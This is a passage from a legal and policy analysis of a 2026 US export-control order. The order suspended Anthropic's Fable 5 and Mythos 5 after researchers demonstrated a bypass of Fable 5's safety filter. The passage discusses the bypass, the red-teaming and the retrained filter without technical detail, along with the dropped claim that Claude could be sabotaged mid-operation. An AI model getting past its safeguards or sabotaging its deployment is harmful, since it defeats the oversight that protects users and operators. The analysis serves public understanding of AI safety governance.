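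On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business.

Three days later a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, and to its own foreign staff, without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that the company's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos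 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

Legion then dropped its suit, so the judge never decided whether the order was lawful. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

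By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests. It had also made four commitments:

- Officials will get earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- The company will quickly investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and tell the government about them.
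- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic says that these commitments partly continue work it was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

### The legal basis

Export lawyers call a letter like this an "is informed" notice. With one, the Commerce Department can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular thing. The requirement applies at once, without the public comments that usually precede a new regulation. The department had earlier used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China.

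Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cites two provisions, neither of which required officials to show that harm was imminent. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the department's regulations, covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

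Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these provisions cover what the department did. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is *released* to that person. Fable 5 users get answers but never see the weights, design or code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

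Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 to make the same point. The opinions remain on the department's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds that the regulations exclude object code from the rule about releases inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of slow, laborious copying doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

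The letter's scope is another difficulty, because the rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Germans as much as to Russians. Mayer Brown considers this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis. The letter also didn't say which controlled item the models were supposed to help someone make or use.

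Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more favorable to the government. Writing on 15 June, before the letter was public, he found the legal framework plausible on its face. Model weights fit the export rules best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would mostly affect the company's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. He also suggested that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to use cyberattack tools. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

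The export argument therefore looks weak, but Congress could strengthen it by passing the remote access bill. That would settle whether the department has the power, but not whether it had good enough reasons to use it in June.

### Two accounts of 12 June

Rozenshtein reports the administration's side as told by David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a reluctant last resort.

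Anthropic disputed both the danger and the process. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company called the order a misunderstanding, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair process.

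It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic refused a fix or only disputed that one was needed. According to Reuters' source, the company began meeting officials daily on Friday 12 June, when the administration contacted it. If that was the first contact about the bypass, Anthropic had less than a day to respond before the letter came, which left very little time to try other remedies before a last resort. A defender of the order could answer that Anthropic could have switched off the public model within hours and kept it off while working on a repair.

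The government has explained its evidence only in outline. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, but gave no supporting facts. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does its technical assessments, but he did not describe what the center had found. He also confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed the letter.

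### The order under six standards

Some of these standards bind the government only if access to a model is speech. The table assumes that it is, at least for Fable 5's written answers, and uses publicly known facts.

| Standard | Result | Missing fact that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incitement test | Fails | None. Better evidence of danger would not supply the intent that the test requires. |
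| Gravity-discounted test | Cannot be judged | How much the order reduced the chance of a serious attack |
| Pentagon Papers standard | Fails | Proof that grave damage was certain to follow at once |
| Licensing safeguards | Fails | None about the danger, since the faults are in the procedure |
| Workplace meaning of "imminent" | Cannot be judged, though the public evidence points to failure | Whether anyone hostile knew of the bypass and could do serious harm with it |
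| Capability threshold | Fails for Fable 5 on Anthropic's tests, cannot be judged for Mythos 5 | The government's own test results, and a published threshold to compare them with |

Nobody in the case was urging anyone to commit a crime. Anthropic had built Fable 5 to refuse such requests, and the people who got around its safeguards were researchers. Even without the intent requirement, the order would fail on the public facts, because the letter did not identify any planned attack. Evidence might have been available, though, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days and the model had been public for only three. The company could have searched its records for other people using the technique, and a clear result either way would have helped officials more than an argument about how dangerous the technique was in principle.

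If the shutdown cost as much per day as the hypothetical three-month delay, which cost $2 billion in total, then the 19 days until customers got Fable 5 back would cost about $420 million. Suppose also that officials feared a cyberattack as damaging as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. Under the gravity-discounted test, the order would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of such an attack by more than 4.2 percentage points.

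If officials believed that the bypass created a 5 percent chance of that attack, the expected loss would be $500 million and the order would pass. But if nine out of ten attackers could have used another model, the order would have prevented only $50 million of expected loss and would fail badly. The formula must also count defenders' losses. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their systems had to stop too, and Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of allied countries.

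Under the Pentagon Papers standard, the government would have had to prove that damage would "surely" follow, but the letter was about a risk that the models would be diverted. The government also avoided the step at which a judge would have asked for proof. The 2026 restrictions lasted 18 days without a judge examining the reasons for them, whereas in 1971 three levels of courts considered the government's evidence against the newspapers in about two weeks.

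The June letter lacked the licensing safeguards. It left Anthropic to apply for a licence but set no deadline for an answer and no standard for what the company had to show, so it would fail even the looser rule for permits that don't depend on content. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, though they can still bring some claims, such as constitutional ones.

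The order ended sooner than the 50 to 57 days that the Supreme Court found too long for a film licence, but it ended only when officials were satisfied, and no rule set them a deadline. Anthropic was negotiating over its future conduct while its newest products were off the market. That resembles the Rhode Island commission's letters to book distributors, except that Lutnick's threat of penalties was explicit. The June executive order's process for sharing models before release is supposed to be voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

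The workplace definition depends on how long ordinary procedures take. AI has no settled ordinary procedure, so the result depends on which alternative the order is compared with. If the alternative was a new regulation, which usually takes many months, almost any serious flaw in a public model would count as imminent. It seems fairer to compare the order with asking Anthropic to repair the filter while Fable 5 stayed online. The repair took less than 18 days, so the danger was imminent only if an attacker was likely to do grave harm within that time. Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result.

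The workplace law would also have forced an earlier hearing. Under its five-day limit, the June order would have lapsed on 17 June unless a judge had heard from Anthropic and extended it.

A capability threshold gives different results for the two models. By Anthropic's description, the underlying model is good enough at hacking to cross any sensible threshold for cyberattacks. But crossing a threshold usually requires a developer to have adequate safeguards, and Fable 5's had been through thousands of hours of attempts to break them, including work with the US government and the British AI Security Institute. Nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and its safety depended on limiting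 access to a small number of organisations. Whether that was enough depends on how well Anthropic chose and supervised them, and little about that is public.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By the company's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two. But it seems to have needed little skill, so it might score high on the third. A scale like this could have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June. But the companies drafting it sell the models, and a government that adopted it would need its own testers to do the scoring.

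### What other models could already do

Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

If those results are right, the order achieved very little of its stated purpose. The letter's concern was that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. A Russian officer who lost access to Fable 5 could do the same work with GPT-5.5, and a Chinese officer could use a Chinese model that American licence rules cannot switch off. The same objection arose in the hydrogen bomb case, but Judge Warren could say that Morland's article was clearer than the sources already in print. Anthropic's results suggest that Fable 5's answers added nothing comparable.

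These tests call for caution because Anthropic ran them to defend its own product, and a tester who already knows where a flaw is can make it easier for a weak model to find. The tests also covered only what the Amazon report showed. Officials could have seen the order as a precaution, reasoning that one successful bypass made a broader one more likely and that Fable 5 had Mythos 5's underlying abilities, which the other models lacked.

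The argument about the next bypass has merit, but it is too broad. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model impossible to bypass, so the same reasoning would justify withdrawing every capable model as soon as anyone found a small gap in its safeguards. The government did not apply this reasoning to anyone else, and Rozenshtein noted reports that it had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials would need some evidence that this bypass made a serious one more likely, such as a test in which the same technique unlocked abilities that only Mythos 5 has. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities.

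Less drastic measures were also available. The department could have limited the order to the countries named in its own rule, although Anthropic might still have had trouble checking where users came from. It could have restricted only Fable 5, since the bypass concerned that model's safeguards and Mythos 5 was already confined to vetted organisations. Or it could have given the company a few days to repair the filter and ordered a shutdown if the repair failed. Because Anthropic ran both models on its own servers and could withdraw them within hours, a short wait would have done little to reduce the government's power to act. But an attacker might have used those days to collect flaws to exploit later, which a shutdown would not undo.

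On 26 June, the day of the second letter, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of trusted partners. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" towards a wider release. Officials evidently had a way to slow a release without taking a product away from existing users.

### The Pentagon's case against the same company

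Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the administration since the winter. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

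On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the statute on supply chain risks. The case did not concern the June letter, and retaliation is a different question from whether a model is dangerous. But Lin had to decide how much support a claim of national security needs, and her answer would be useful to anyone challenging an order like the one in June.

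The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum written after the President and Hegseth had made their announcements. It warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it has no access to models once they run on military systems, and the government stopped relying on the claim. Lin concluded that officials had no "articulable basis" to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She accepted that courts owe deference on national security, but cited *Holder*, the decision on training for terrorist groups, to show that judges must still do their own job.

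She also looked at whether officials had behaved as though the danger were real. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as *essential* to national security. The day after it, the official who wrote the memorandum told the company that they were "very close" to a deal. The statute required the department to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Officials had stated this finding in writing, but nothing showed that they had considered any alternatives.

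Several of these criticisms fit the June order. Officials gave no evidence in the letter, offered no hearing first, and gave no public sign that they had considered a narrower measure. If Reuters' source is right, they had approved Fable 5's release only days before. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which would help someone trying to prove it was another punishment.

The June order still had stronger grounds than the Pentagon's designation. An outside company had demonstrated a bypass in a product that anyone could use, which is a much better reason for haste than a quarrel over contract terms. The government also lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved the filter, as we would expect if the safeguards had been its real concern. A judge applying Lin's approach might have demanded the evidence and a prompt hearing but left the order in place for a few days.

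Lin's view is also not final. Anthropic had challenged a parallel designation, made under a different procurement law, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the government two to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk in the department's systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November.

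The two courts applied different statutes, so both could be right. The September ruling matters more for the next AI export order, because Legion sued in Washington, and any appeal in a similar case would go to the D.C. Circuit. That court gives the government considerable latitude to judge risks in its own computer systems, but a licence rule that switches off a product for hundreds of millions of private users is a much wider use of power.

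The D.C. Circuit has also required fair procedure in some security cases. In August, in a case brought by Hesai, a technology company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", the court required the government to give notice and a chance to rebut the unclassified evidence unless it shows a particular need for urgency. A future challenger to an AI export order would probably do better to demand that evidence than to argue the harm was not imminent.
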